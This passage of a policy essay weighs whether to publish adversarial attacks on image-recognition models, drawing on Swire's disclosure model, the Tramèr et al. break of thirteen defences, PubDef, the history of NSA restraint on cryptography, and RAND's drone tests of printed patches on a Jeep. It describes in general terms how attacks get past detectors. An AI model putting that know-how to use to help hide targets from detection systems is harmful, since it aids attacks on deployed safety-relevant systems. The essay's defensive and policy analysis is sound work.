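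Security researchers have mostly held this view on the strength of experience. Park and Park found no rigorous analysis of it and built a game-theoretic model. In the model, "good" hackers report the flaws they find so that the owner can fix them, and "bad" hackers exploit or sell them. Each hacker chooses which system to examine. Examining an open system costs nothing, while examining a closed one takes some expense or effort. If several hackers examine the same system, hacker i finds the flaw first with probability

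pᵢ = w(sᵢ) / Σⱼ w(sⱼ)

where s is a hacker's skill, w is a weight that rises with skill, and the sum covers everyone who examines that system.

Bad hackers usually gain more from a flaw than good ones do, so they are more willing to put in the effort to examine a closed system. Suppose, using invented figures, that examining one takes $5,000 worth of effort, and that a good hacker can expect $2,000 in rewards and reputation while a bad one can expect $50,000. Only the bad hacker will examine the system. Park and Park prove that, when there are enough hackers, closed systems are more likely than open ones to have their flaws found first by somebody who will exploit them. The number needn't be very large. If an average of five hackers from a large pool examine a system, the chance that nobody examines it is under 1%.

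This argument supports openness about public architectures, which anyone can examine for almost nothing. It applies less well to a model inside a military drone. Honest outsiders have no lawful way to examine that model, and an opponent may have no way to do so either until a drone crashes. The argument also depends on a well-meaning hacker's report leading to a repair, which often doesn't happen in image recognition. The benefit of openness is disputed even for ordinary software. Anderson argues in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* that, under quite reasonable assumptions, making flaws easier or harder to find helps attackers and defenders equally.

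### When disclosure helps security

Peter Swire, a law professor who had been the Clinton administration's chief counsellor for privacy, tried to work out why computer security experts and soldiers disagree so completely about secrecy. The first group says there is no security through obscurity, and the second says that loose lips sink ships. According to the summary in Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, his 2004 article asks how much a disclosure would help attackers by revealing something they would otherwise have missed, and how much it would help defenders to improve their defences. The answers give four cases:

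| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain | Open source |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military | Information sharing |

A city's street map is an example of the public domain case, since everyone already has it and publishing it again changes nothing. Information sharing is the hardest case. If banks circulate the details of a new fraud, they can block it, but any criminal who sees the circular can copy the fraud.

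Swire distinguished military secrets from open-source software partly because their defenders differ. An army knows who its people are and can order them to fix things, so it can improve its defences without telling the world. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, cite his example of land mines, whose locations an army keeps secret because outsiders have little to teach it. The users of a popular program, by contrast, are scattered strangers, and nobody can order them to install a fix or warn them all without also warning the attackers.

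The other difference is how often an attacker can try. In an earlier draft, *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, Swire imagines a pit covered with leaves on the path to his house. The pit may well catch the first trespasser but is much less likely to catch the second, especially if the first survived and told his friends. Attackers can easily probe firewalls, mass-market software and encryption again and again, so they soon find the traps hidden there. The defender can restore the surprise by filling in old pits and digging new ones between attacks.

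A general attack paper, such as one that introduces a better way to compute patches, mostly fits the open-source case. The people who might need to defend themselves include carmakers, phone companies, hospitals and other countries' armies, and no one could list them all. How much the paper helps attackers depends on what they could have worked out themselves. A minor variation on a well-known attack is close to the public domain case, while a much stronger attack released with working code is closer to information sharing.

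A finding about one fielded model falls under the military case in Swire's model. The defenders are a programme office and its contractor, who can read an internal report, so publication would mainly help the opponent. Swire's model therefore supports keeping such findings secret, as does the proposal to keep methods open and findings secret.

The case for keeping a detector secret depends on the opponent having few chances to learn how it behaves. If a country flies hundreds of identical drones over a front line for months, the other side can watch which vehicles they strike and which they pass over. It learns a little about the detector from each flight, so secrecy offers less protection over time. Retraining the detector restores that protection only if the new model fails on different patterns from the old one.

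Swire also warned that the open-source view depends on three assumptions that can fail: disclosure gives attackers little help, it leads to better defences, and it spreads those defences to others. For image recognition, the second assumption has been tested hardest.

### Thirteen defences that did not hold

The best-known evidence for publishing attacks comes from *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), in which Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues got past all thirteen defences they had selected from the three leading machine-learning conferences. Twelve of the defences protected image classifiers and one protected speech recognition. The researchers chose each one to illustrate a different idea, and reported on all thirteen whatever the result.

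They did so with adaptive attacks, which an attacker designs for one particular defence. The researchers who proposed the defences already knew to test against such attacks, and the share who did so had risen from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. But many had reused an attack adapted to an earlier defence, or had set up a suitable attack badly.

One of the thirteen, "The Odds are Odd", relied on adversarial examples reacting to random noise differently from ordinary pictures. It added noise to each input and rejected the input if the model's scores moved too much. The paper reported that this caught 71.4% of attacks. Tramèr and colleagues noticed that standard attacks are detectable because some make the model unusually confident in the wrong label, while others stop just across the decision boundary, where noise easily changes the label back. They therefore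 took an ordinary picture of another class and altered the attacked image until the model gave it nearly the same scores as that picture. The defence then caught only 17% of attacks, or 10% in a more elaborate version. When they also averaged over the random noise while computing the attack, it caught none.

Tramèr and colleagues broke another defence mostly by adjusting the kind of attack it had already been tested against. The defence combined several networks trained to differ in how they rated the wrong answers, and its paper reported 48.4% accuracy under attack. Tripling the attack's step size reduced accuracy to 26%. Running 250 steps instead of 10 reduced it to 10%, and making three attempts per image reduced it to 7%. A different type of attack, which starts from a badly distorted image and works back towards the original, fooled the defence on the remaining images.

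The table gives results for six of the image defences, all on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The attacker could change each pixel by up to about 3% of the brightness range, or 1% for the diverse ensemble.

| Defence | Idea | Accuracy under the earlier attack | Accuracy under the adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-Winners Take All, with adversarial training | Keep only the strongest signals in each layer | 50.0% | 0.16% |
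| Error-correcting codes | Many yes/no classifiers whose answers spell out a code for each class | 57% | under 5% |
| Diverse ensemble | Several networks that rate wrong answers differently | 48.4% | 0% |
| Mixup inference | Average the results over blends with other pictures | about 57% | 43.9% |
| ME-Net, standard training | Delete random pixels and reconstruct the picture | 35% | 15% |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training, generative version | One detector per class, trained on altered pictures | 55% | 37% |

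Some of these models stayed fairly accurate, but not always because of the defence. The model underneath Mixup inference scored 42.5% without it, so the defence had added almost nothing. Tramèr and colleagues said that some of the underlying ideas may still have merit, but that the original tests had been too weak to show it.

Before submitting their paper, Tramèr and colleagues contacted the teams behind all thirteen defences and offered them code or altered examples to check the results. Twelve teams acknowledged that the attacks worked, and one did not answer the first message. The researchers then released the code for every attack to make their results reproducible and encourage others to re-test proposed defences. They also described their failed attempts and how they found each weakness. Earlier papers had usually shown only the final attack, which the researchers suspected was partly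 why people kept testing defences badly.

Advocates of publication argue that people would still trust these defences if nobody had published attacks on them. The argument is quite convincing, because expert reviewers had accepted all thirteen papers and most of the authors had made a real effort to break their own work. Verma and Swami created the error-correcting design, and Swami is apparently the same Army researcher who had helped to attack MetaMind's classifier. If a military programme had adopted the design because of the reported 57%, it would have been relying on a model that is right less than 5% of the time under a competent attack.

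A secret red team could have found the same faults, since anyone could get the source code by asking. But it would have told only its customer, and the next team of academics would probably have repeated the mistakes. Publication also gave attackers fairly little help, because Tramèr and colleagues built every attack from well-known techniques.

### Defences that came out of the attacks

Exposing a bad defence isn't the same as producing a good one. The most durable defence so far is adversarial training, which uses attacks as part of the training process. The developer looks for weights θ that solve

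min over θ of the average of [ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ], with no pixel of δ larger than ε

where x is a training image, y its correct label, δ the change an attacker makes and L the loss. The inner part is the attacker's problem of finding the most damaging change within the limit. Developers usually approximate it with projected gradient descent, which takes many small steps of the fast gradient sign method and, after each one, pulls any pixel that has moved more than ε back to the limit. The outer part is ordinary training on the resulting images. The attack runs again as the weights change, so that the model keeps meeting examples that mislead its current version.

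Adversarial training produces a weak defence when the attack used in training is weak. Tramèr and colleagues found that an adversarially trained network of a standard design kept over 40% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack. The version of ME-Net that combined adversarial training with random pixel deletion fell to 32%, probably because its training attack was too weak. This is some of the clearest evidence that publishing attacks helps defenders, since developers can't train against strong attacks they don't know about.

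Adversarial training has major drawbacks, though. In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023) estimate that it adds 100 to more than 1,000 times the computation of normal training. The model also performs worse on ordinary inputs, partly because it learns to ignore faint patterns that are useful but easy for an attacker to fake.

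Certified defences rely on proof instead of testing. For the linear classifier with 10,000 pixels, an ε just above 0.005 was enough to flip the label. The same arithmetic proves that no attack with an ε below 0.005 can flip it, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. Deep networks are harder to certify because the range of possible outputs has to be bounded layer by layer, and the bounds become loose. Another approach classifies many noisy copies of the picture, takes a majority vote, and uses the size of the majority to calculate how much the picture can change without altering the result. In practice, the guarantees usually cover only faint changes to pixels, not a printed sheet on the roof of a truck.

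Neither approach has solved the problem. In *PubDef*, Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues (2023) wrote that progress had slowed dramatically after the introduction of adversarial training, and that they saw no clear path to strong robustness in any deployable model. Rando and colleagues reached much the same conclusion in 2025.

Sitawarin and colleagues responded by assuming a weaker attacker. In their setting, the owner keeps the weights and training data secret and blocks repeated queries, and the attacker cannot train a surrogate. The attacker can only download public models, compute an attack on one of them and hope that it transfers to the target. This is much like the position of an adversary who faces a secret military detector and cannot send it test pictures.

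Their defence, PubDef, trains one model on both ordinary pictures and pictures altered by published attacks using public models. In a small trial with four public models and one attack method, they considered a defender who trains four separate models, each against attacks from one public model, and chooses between them at random. The best such strategy averaged 73.0% accuracy. A single model trained against attacks from all four public models scored between 90.4% and 96.3%. The full defence needed only three or four public models, provided that their developers had trained them in different ways.

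They then tested it with 24 public models and 11 attack algorithms, which makes 264 combinations, and reported accuracy under whichever combination did the most damage. ImageNet is a large standard collection of photographs:

| Model, tested on ImageNet | Accuracy without an attack | Accuracy under the strongest transfer attack |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 80.4% | 0.0% |
| Best adversarially trained model of the same design | 63.0% | 36.2% |
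| PubDef | 78.6% | 63.0% |

PubDef's result under attack was 62%, according to the paper's abstract. PubDef is probably the best example of open research producing protection, since its developers needed both the published attacks and the public models. It also shows that secrecy and openness can work together, because the defence relies on secret weights and public methods. One of the five researchers was at a Saudi state research centre, and developers in any other country can use the method too.

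PubDef's assumptions fit a criminal with little money better than a hostile state. A state can collect aerial photographs and train its own surrogate model, but the tests excluded attackers who do this. The tests also used small changes to image files given to classifiers, so they do not show how well a detector trained this way would resist painted patterns or patches.

### If attacks keep winning

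The main objection to free publication is that attackers have been ahead for more than a decade. If a fix for an image model is unavailable, or lowers its accuracy by a fifth, publishing the attack helps attackers now and defenders at some uncertain later date. In Swire's terms, a general attack paper would then move from the open-source case towards the military one. Shevlane and Dafoe likewise warn that although disclosure often favours defenders in software, AI researchers can't assume the same of their field.

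One reply is that people can act on a weakness without repairing the model. Raff and colleagues argue that most companies should change the system around the model before paying for a robust one. An army that knows patches can hide trucks from its detector can use radar or a second camera angle to check that a road is empty, or have an analyst look at the pictures before a convoy moves. If it believed the detector's reported accuracy, it would have little reason to take these precautions. Knowing that no reliable defence exists is therefore useful to the defender, perhaps more useful than a modest improvement to the model.

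The value of a robust model also depends on how often attacks happen. Raff and colleagues derive a rule for the case where all mistakes are equally bad and the robust model defeats every attack. If the normal model has accuracy A and a fraction p of its inputs are attacks, the robust model is worthwhile only if it gives up less than A × p in accuracy. If the normal model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks, the robust model must give up less than 0.95 percentage points.

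Real robust models don't defeat every attack, and the ImageNet figures allow for this. If p is the share of pictures that are attacked, overall accuracy with no defence is 80.4% × (1 − p), because the model gets every attacked picture wrong. With adversarial training it is 63.0% × (1 − p) + 36.2% × p, which is higher only when p is above about 32%. For PubDef the break-even point is just under 3%. On these figures, defences went from hardly ever being worth the lost accuracy to being worthwhile against fairly rare attacks, at least where the attacker has to rely on public models. The threshold is lower still if a mistake under attack does more harm than an ordinary one, as it may well do when the picture shows a hidden missile launcher.

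Another weakness of the objection is that armies also want to hide their own vehicles, and a published attack may help them do that. A country whose opponent depends more heavily on image recognition could gain from publication even if nobody ever finds a good defence. The country that depends on it most could lose, and that may well be the country paying for the research.

These replies only partly answer the objection, because adding a second sensor to a fleet of drones can take years, while an attacker can print a pattern in an afternoon. The case for publishing is strong where a paper corrects false confidence or gives developers something to train against. It is weaker for a ready-to-use attack on a well-known weakness, which teaches defenders little and saves attackers some work.

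### Warning the people affected

Someone who finds a flaw in ordinary software usually warns the vendor privately before publishing it. Under this practice, called coordinated disclosure, the vendor prepares a fix and the finder publishes the flaw once users can install the fix. Public databases give each flaw a severity score and an identifier that people can use to tell which flaw a fix is for.

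In July 2022 Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and a Stanford programme on technology and geopolitics held a workshop on whether this process could work for machine learning. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Lohn and colleagues, 2023) reported the results. Its contributors included people from industry and academia, and the head of test and evaluation at the Pentagon's chief AI office.

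Musser and colleagues found several reasons why the usual process fits badly. The flaws arise from how the training data and the training algorithm interact, so developers often can't predict them before training the model. Fixing a flaw may mean retraining the whole model, which can be expensive, can make it worse on normal inputs, and may not work. Musser and colleagues therefore expected organisations to be more likely to keep using systems with known flaws and try to limit the damage.

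Flaws can also be short-lived or specific to one copy of a model. A company that retrains constantly may have a different model by the time it reads the report. If it fine-tunes separate copies for many devices, an attack that works on one copy may fail on another, and so may a fix. It is also often unclear what counts as a flaw. Wearing sunglasses makes face recognition harder, but few people would call that an attack or expect the vendor to fix it.

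The participants nevertheless wanted researchers and companies to try extending existing security processes to machine learning, and wanted companies to set up ways to share information about attacks. They also recommended public funding for open-source security tools, and test beds or audits in addition to written standards. They saw no need then to rewrite anti-hacking laws to cover attacks on AI.

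Tramèr and colleagues' notice worked because each defence had named authors they could email. A popular public architecture has no such owner to warn. Its original developers may have moved on, and they don't know everyone who has downloaded the weights. Even if a warning arrives, there may be nobody to deal with it. In a survey of 28 companies that Raff and colleagues cite, only six were ready to assign staff to building robust models.

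Military users are the hardest to warn privately. A researcher who breaks a public detector has no way of knowing that a missile programme started from the same weights, because the programme keeps this secret. If the researcher publishes the attack, the programme's engineers can read the paper and test their own model without revealing that they use it. An open paper may be the only outside warning such users ever get. However, their opponent can read it on the same day, and may need less time to print an adversarial pattern than the programme needs to retrain and re-test its detector.

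A defence ministry could reduce this disadvantage by accepting reports of new attacks a few months before publication, without having to confirm which systems they affect. Researchers would still publish on a fixed date, so civilian developers would be warned too. The notice period would have to be long enough for the ministry to test its models and change its procedures, but it should not depend on a complete fix, which could delay publication indefinitely.

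## The case for holding some attack research back

A notice period delays an attack paper by a few months, but researchers still publish the full attack. Some people who study AI misuse think researchers should sometimes go further by leaving out the code, sharing it with only a few people, or not publishing at all.

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research harms security more than it helps in a significant share of cases, and more often than publishing computer security research does. They count only the effects on security, so a paper that fails their test may still deserve publication for its scientific or economic benefits. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, take a firmer position, though on model weights rather than papers. They think developers should withhold the weights of some very capable general-purpose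 models, at least at first, and that governments should enforce this when the stakes are high enough. One of their reasons, which applies equally to attack code, is that nobody can undo a release, whereas a team that waits can still publish later.

None of these researchers asks governments to classify papers on general attack methods. They mostly discuss smaller steps that authors, funders and developers could take.

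### A new method and a ready-made patch

Shevlane and Dafoe list the conditions that decide whether a publication helps attackers or defenders more. They don't discuss military image recognition, but two invented cases show how the conditions would apply to it. In one, a team publishes a successor to the fast gradient sign method whose attacks transfer more often between models. In the other, a team publishes a patch that hides trucks from an object detector that many organisations use on aerial pictures. The patch comes as a printable file, with code that computes versions for other vehicles.

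Publication matters less if attackers would have found the knowledge themselves or got it from one another. The gradient method depends on an original idea that few people outside research could have had, so publishing it gives even a capable army something new. But the gain may be small, because the army already has older methods that work fairly well. The patch needs no new idea, so an army with good machine-learning engineers could probably compute its own from published methods, while a militia without engineers probably couldn't.

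Attackers also have to be able to use what they read. Shevlane and Dafoe expect publication to help most in a "Goldilocks zone" of attackers who are skilled enough to apply the research but not to produce it. Suppose 100 armies and armed groups want to hide trucks from the detector. Five could make the patch unaided, 20 could make it with a paper that explains how, and 80 could print it from a file and fix it to a roof. Publishing the paper without the file would help 15 of them, and adding the file would help another 60. The gradient method takes much more work to use, because an attacker still has to choose a surrogate model, collect aerial pictures and compute a pattern that works in print.

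How much a publication helps defenders depends on whether they learn something new from it and how many people then work on a fix. Publishing the gradient method helps them because anyone who proposes a defence can test it against the new attack, and developers can use the attack in adversarial training. Some dangerous knowledge is harder to use for defence. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that a centrifuge blueprint doesn't help anyone build a better bunker. The patch is useful mainly to organisations that run the detector. They would want to know how often the detector fails, which a paper could report without including the file. Those who wanted to test their own fine-tuned copies would need the file, but the researchers could send it to them privately.

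Neither case has a complete fix. Users of the detector could retrain it on pictures that contain the published patch, and it would probably learn to find trucks under that pattern, but an attacker could then use the code to look for another. Shevlane and Dafoe also ask whether defenders can at least detect an attack. A person would easily notice a bright printed sheet on a truck, but if the detector selects which frames an analyst sees, the analyst may never look at that truck.

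Finally, a fix has to reach the people who need it. Ordinary software often updates itself over the internet, but door locks can't. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from a single ordinary key, and locksmiths called him irresponsible. The only complete remedy was to replace the master-key system, one building at a time. A widely used detector has the same problem, because everyone who has fine-tuned it must retrain and test their own copy. Retraining and testing take just as long after a new gradient method appears, but fewer attackers can exploit the delay.

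Under these conditions, the team with the gradient method should publish it, and the team with the patch should describe the result but withhold the file and the code. Releasing the file would help many more attackers than the paper alone would, and the paper contains most of what defenders need.

Shevlane and Dafoe complicate this by advising researchers to judge a whole line of work rather than a single paper, because later work often removes the limitations that made a result seem harmless. When OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 in 2019, some critics said its text was too hard to steer to be useful for disinformation, but other teams soon began to solve that problem. A better gradient method could likewise end up in code for making adversarial patches. Taken strictly, this advice could justify holding back nearly all attack research, so it needs a limit. A sensible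 limit might be to hold work back only when researchers adapt a general method to a likely military target, such as vehicles seen from the air.

### What restraint could still protect

Any case for restraint has to account for the attack methods that are already public. In *Hacking AI*, a primer for policymakers from the Georgetown centre, Lohn (2020) found that attack code had spread widely while defences struggled to keep up. To show how easy an attack was, he and his colleagues altered a photograph of a university building until a standard classifier labelled it a triceratops with 99.9% confidence. They made many versions in one afternoon, each with no more than 20 lines of code that ran in about a second. Lohn compared fixing such weaknesses to fixing hardware faults, which is much harder than patching software.

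He recommended weighing the new risks before using machine learning, expecting only short-lived gains from new defences, and relying on backup components and human oversight. He also thought the United States might do well to hold back from attacking other countries' models, partly to keep the goodwill of AI researchers. That would limit the government's use of attacks without restricting what academics write about them, and he did not conclude that researchers should publish less.

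Lohn's finding has mixed implications for publication. Withholding one more general method protects very little if attack tools are already widely available, and the literature has grown a great deal since 2020. But publishing is less likely to lead to a fix if defences lag, as they mostly still do.

The triceratops was also an easy case because Lohn's team had an exact copy of the classifier and edited an image file. Lohn compared this to recovering a crashed spy drone and designing camouflage against its model. Twenty lines of code don't produce a printed sheet that still works when the drone climbs or clouds cover the sun. Physical attacks tested from the air on real vehicles are expensive to develop and much less common than attack code, so holding back research on them could still make a difference.

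### The NSA and the cryptographers

The best-known attempt to make academics hold back unclassified research concerned cryptography. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published ideas on which modern encryption is based. Although they had used no classified material, the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, regarded their technique as classified, according to an internal history quoted by Corrigan-Gibbs (2014). *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) explains that the government feared open papers would give other countries ciphers the NSA couldn't easily break, alert them to weaknesses in the ciphers they already used, and endanger American codes.

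In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, which was about to hold a symposium that included several cryptography papers. He warned that the researchers might be breaking arms-export law. Meyer gave only his home address, but reporters discovered that he worked for the National Security Agency (NSA). The agency's director, Bobby Inman, denied that it had tried to suppress research and cited a Senate committee's finding that Meyer had acted on his own. Stanford's lawyer told Martin Hellman that publication was legal, but that he could still go to jail if a court disagreed. Hellman presented his two students' work for them that October, and the government took no action.

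The Patent Office went further and used its power to order inventors to keep quiet. In 1978 it told George Davida, an engineer at the University of Wisconsin in Milwaukee, that he could face a $10,000 fine and two years in prison if he disclosed the principles of his encryption device, but it didn't say why. Reason's *Data Privacy* recounts that the inventors of a voice scrambler for citizens' band radio received an order that April and learned from their lawyers that the NSA was behind it. After public protests, the government lifted Davida's order in June and the other in October.

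The NSA also tried to influence research grants. In 1980 it told the National Science Foundation, the main civilian funder of basic research, that openly publishing work proposed by Leonard Adleman and Ronald Rivest would seriously harm national security, and suggested that the two men discuss funding with the NSA instead. Adleman feared that his work would end up classified, and the foundation funded both men itself. Adleman's grant required him to let the foundation review any results that might need classifying, and to wait up to 60 days before publishing them. Rivest's university objected to this wording and negotiated a different version.

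Inman had also sought a law to restrict cryptography research, similar to the Atomic Energy Act, but found no political support. A study group of academics and the NSA's general counsel then considered compulsory review of papers and rejected it, partly because the members had no security clearances and so couldn't judge how much secrecy was needed. They recommended a voluntary system instead, in which nobody had to take part or comply. Authors would send manuscripts to the NSA at the same time as to a journal, and the NSA would explain any objections as far as it could. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, three appointed by the president's science adviser and two by the NSA's director.

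By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers under this system and raised concerns about two, which it resolved to everyone's satisfaction. Davida, the only member of the group to dissent, worried that voluntary review would become compulsory. He had some reason to, since according to the MacNeil-Lehrer Report's *Cryptography* (1982), Inman, by then at the CIA, had twice told scientists that the government might impose restraint if they didn't practise it themselves.

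The system lasted about a decade. Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs that it "fell apart" because the uses of cryptography had multiplied. The damage was also smaller than he had feared, since other countries adopted the new techniques slowly. Looking back, he said he would have been more interested in how quickly strong encryption could reach companies. He cited the theft of design data for the F-35 fighter as an example of the harm weak civilian security can cause.

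Most of the cryptographers cooperated and few of their papers caused trouble, which is encouraging for anyone who wants a light, voluntary review of attack papers. But cryptography was a field of a few dozen researchers who published fewer than 100 papers a year, and Wallerstein doubted that the arrangement would suit larger fields. Waseda University's list of papers on adversarial examples now grows by more than 100 a month, though not all of them concern images. Inman's fears were exaggerated, but that doesn't show that fears about attack papers are too. The cryptographers were publishing a means of protection, and a ready-made adversarial patch offers much less protection to anyone.

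Hellman asked the NSA's staff which topics he should avoid, but they were too cautious to tell him. A defence ministry would be in the same position with image recognition, because asking one team to withhold a patch against a particular detector would hint that its drones use that detector. A fixed delay for every practical attack on aerial detectors would avoid that hint, and would cover far fewer papers than a review of the whole field.

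### Delayed code, vetted access and review

The simplest form of restraint is to publish a paper on time and its code later. Readers learn that the attack works and how well, and skilled ones can rebuild it. The delay mainly affects attackers who can run a program but couldn't write it. A paper on an adversarial patch would also have to leave out any sharp, full-size picture of the pattern, since a reader could print it from the page.

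Delays don't always last as long as researchers intend. While OpenAI was releasing GPT-2 in stages, two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version to show that holding it back was futile. Delaying the release of code also makes papers harder to check. Tramèr and colleagues could break thirteen defences partly because they could examine the code, and attack papers need the same scrutiny. A claim that a patch hides 90% of trucks may rest on badly chosen test pictures, and an army could waste a lot of money responding to it.

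Independent checking is easier if selected researchers have the code. Seger and colleagues suggest a similar approach for capable models, giving access to researchers and auditors instead of releasing the models publicly. The code for the aerial patch could go to a few university groups, the detector's developers and defence ministries, on condition that they don't pass it on. A testing service would restrict access further, since outsiders would submit a detector and receive only its failure rate. This could work for a civilian mapping company, but a military programme is unlikely to send its model to a university server.

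Somebody also has to decide who qualifies. Limiting the list to allied countries would exclude many capable researchers, while opening it to every university would hardly restrict anything. The people on the list would have some reason not to offend whoever controls it. Shevlane and Dafoe acknowledge that openness currently lets outsiders see some of what AI laboratories do, which is necessary for holding them to account. If only approved groups can test aerial detectors with the strongest attacks, the public may have to trust a ministry's claim that its drones can tell an army truck from a bus.

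Funders could ask applicants how they will handle dangerous results, but funders may not recognise the danger in advance. The NSA approved a grant application from Rivest, who then used the money to help develop RSA, a widely used encryption system. According to the agency's history, the proposal was so general that reviewers "did not spot the threat". American funders could pay for the extra work of warning affected users, but requiring researchers to withhold unclassified results of fundamental research would conflict with NSDD-189.

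Conference reviewers see the finished paper, so they can judge it better. They could ask authors to remove a print-ready file as a condition of acceptance, or send doubtful cases to a small panel. But by then it may be too late, because researchers often post their papers online before a conference accepts them. Hellman made a similar point when he said cryptographers would "give 100 talks" before submitting a paper. Reviewers would also need advice from both civilian users and soldiers. During the cryptography dispute, a report from NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, proposed that officials thinking of restricting research should consider its contributions outside the military.

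### If somebody else would publish it anyway

One objection to all these measures is that another team will soon find and publish the same thing, perhaps in a country with no such rules. The objection is serious in image recognition, where the basic tools are free and capable researchers work in many countries. American restraint would not have stopped the Chinese company Tencent, which in 2019 demonstrated three attacks on Tesla cars, two of them against machine-learning components, and posted a video.

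Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should disregard the argument that another team would publish anyway. If every team follows it, the field will publish things that nearly everyone in it would prefer to keep back. They suggest that researchers ask instead which decision they would want everyone in the field to make. This is a good answer where the field can agree on a rule. Before the Second World War, physicists agreed to stop publishing their basic research on atomic energy, even before the government had grasped its importance, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *A 'threat' to free research*. They saw war approaching and were awed by what their work might lead to. Researchers who study adversarial patches have no comparable shared fear, and some of them work for rival states.

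Even so, rediscovery takes time and effort, and rivals with good scientists still benefit from reading other people's results. The Soviet Union had capable physicists, but it still gained from the publication of American wartime radar research, according to the National Academies' *The Historical Context of National Security Concerns About Science and Technology* (1982). That research also benefited American universities and industry enormously, so keeping it secret would have hurt them.

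How much a delay achieves depends on what defenders do with it. Suppose a team finds an adversarial patch that fools the aerial detector, users need 12 months to retrain and test their copies, and another group will publish the same patch in 4 months. If the team publishes immediately, the users are exposed for 12 months. If it warns them privately and waits, they are exposed for 8 months, or longer if the other group uses the patch before publishing it. If it waits without warning them, they start work only when the other group publishes, so they are still exposed for 12 months, starting 4 months later.

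## The case that laboratory attacks matter little on the battlefield

Publishing, delaying or classifying an attack matters to soldiers only if the attack works outside the laboratory, and some researchers think most published attacks wouldn't. If an adversarial patch stops working once a drone climbs above the treetops, the paper describing it gives an enemy very little. An army would then hide a truck better by parking it in a barn than by using methods from the literature.

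The most thorough version of this view comes from RAND, a non-profit research organisation that does a lot of work for the Pentagon. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) concluded that attacks designed to hide objects threaten American military AI less than academic papers imply. They found such attacks hard to design and deploy, and often less effective than older tricks. Lohn, one of the seven authors, had produced the triceratops two years earlier, so the team didn't doubt that the attacks work on a computer.

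They analyzed an imagined search in which American forces use cameras, imaging radar and intercepted communications to look for a valuable enemy vehicle. Analysts can look at only a small percentage of the material, so AI models search all of it and the analysts check what the models find. The enemy wants the models to miss the vehicle. The team assumed that the enemy could change the scene but not the image files, because somebody inside the American network could do far more destructive things than adjust pixels.

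### A Jeep under a drone

For the camera part, Zhang and colleagues drove a Jeep Wrangler around a remote property with some buildings, dense foliage and open high desert. A professional photographer used a drone to film it from up to 400 feet, the limit under American aviation rules. The team attached printed patches to the Jeep for some runs but not others, and also laid patches on the ground along its route.

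They ran the footage through three object detectors, all built on the public Faster R-CNN architecture but trained on different images. Two were trained on overhead images of towns and suburbs (the public datasets xView and Cars Overhead with Context), and the third on drone footage of a Humvee in a desert. None had a "Jeep" class. Two labelled the Jeep as some kind of vehicle, while the xView one often labelled it a building. But without patches all three drew a box around the Jeep in most frames, and the team mainly wanted to know whether the patches would disrupt that box.

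The test favoured the attacker. The team had complete knowledge of the detectors, used only colours that a printer can reproduce, and computed one patch to work at different sizes, using the averaging method behind the 3D-printed turtle. When they pasted patches into image files, detection fell to nearly zero for all three detectors.

The printed patches did much worse. In example frames from about 100 feet, two of the detectors split the Jeep into two objects. This error hardly hides the Jeep, because an analyst who checked either box would see a vehicle. Above about 100 feet, the camera could no longer resolve the pattern clearly, and the patches stopped working.

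Zhang and colleagues then compared their 400-foot ceiling with a more realistic case, an aircraft at 25,000 feet looking sideways from 250 kilometres away. They concluded that an enemy would need patches at least as big as football fields, which could protect a fixed site but not a moving vehicle.

The football field comparison probably overstates the problem. With the same camera, a pattern that fails beyond 100 feet would have to be 250 times as wide to work at 25,000 feet. But a surveillance aircraft carries a much longer lens, which it needs to see the vehicle at all. The number of pixels that cover the patch matters more than the distance. The attacker's difficulty is that a patch on a roof is always smaller than the vehicle. If a detector can recognise a truck that is 20 pixels long, a patch a third of that length spans about 7 pixels, which is too few for a detailed pattern.

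A defender can exploit this. The team suggested training a detector to recognise targets at the smallest possible size, which forces the attacker to use larger patches. Another option is to enlarge and shrink each image and run a separate detector at each size. A patch might fool one detector but is unlikely to fool them all, and an analyst could check any image on which they disagree.

### One frame in a hundred

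Zhang and colleagues also argued that even an excellent patch would fail to hide a moving vehicle from a video camera. If the patch worked in 99% of frames, at 30 frames a second, the detector would still detect the vehicle in 0.01 × 30 = 0.3 frames a second, or about once every 3.3 seconds. They thought a clever algorithm could combine these detections into an accurate track.

They noted that the calculation assumes uncorrelated errors, meaning that a failure in one frame makes a failure in the next no more likely. A patch that fails in 1% of frames produces an average of 18 detections a minute whether or not the errors are correlated. But correlation affects when those detections occur, which matters to an enemy driver.

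Two consecutive frames are a thirtieth of a second apart and show almost the same scene, so a patch that works in one will usually work in the next. As a simple alternative, suppose that the patch succeeds or fails for ten seconds at a time, as the angle and the light change. It still works 99% of the time, but the vehicle's chance of never being detected is very different:

| Time under the camera | Chance of staying hidden if frames fail independently | Chance of staying hidden if ten-second stretches fail together |
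|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 5% | 99% |
| 1 minute | about 1 in 70 million | 94% |
| 10 minutes | effectively zero | 55% |

In the second case, the detector picks up the vehicle about once every 17 minutes, for ten continuous seconds each time. A truck crossing one exposed stretch of road would probably go undetected.

The Jeep test suggests that failures tend to occur together. The patches had some effect at low altitude and none higher up, so the drone's height determined the result for long runs of frames. This helps an attacker who knows the camera will stay low, but if the camera climbs, the patch fails in every frame and the assumed 99% no longer applies.

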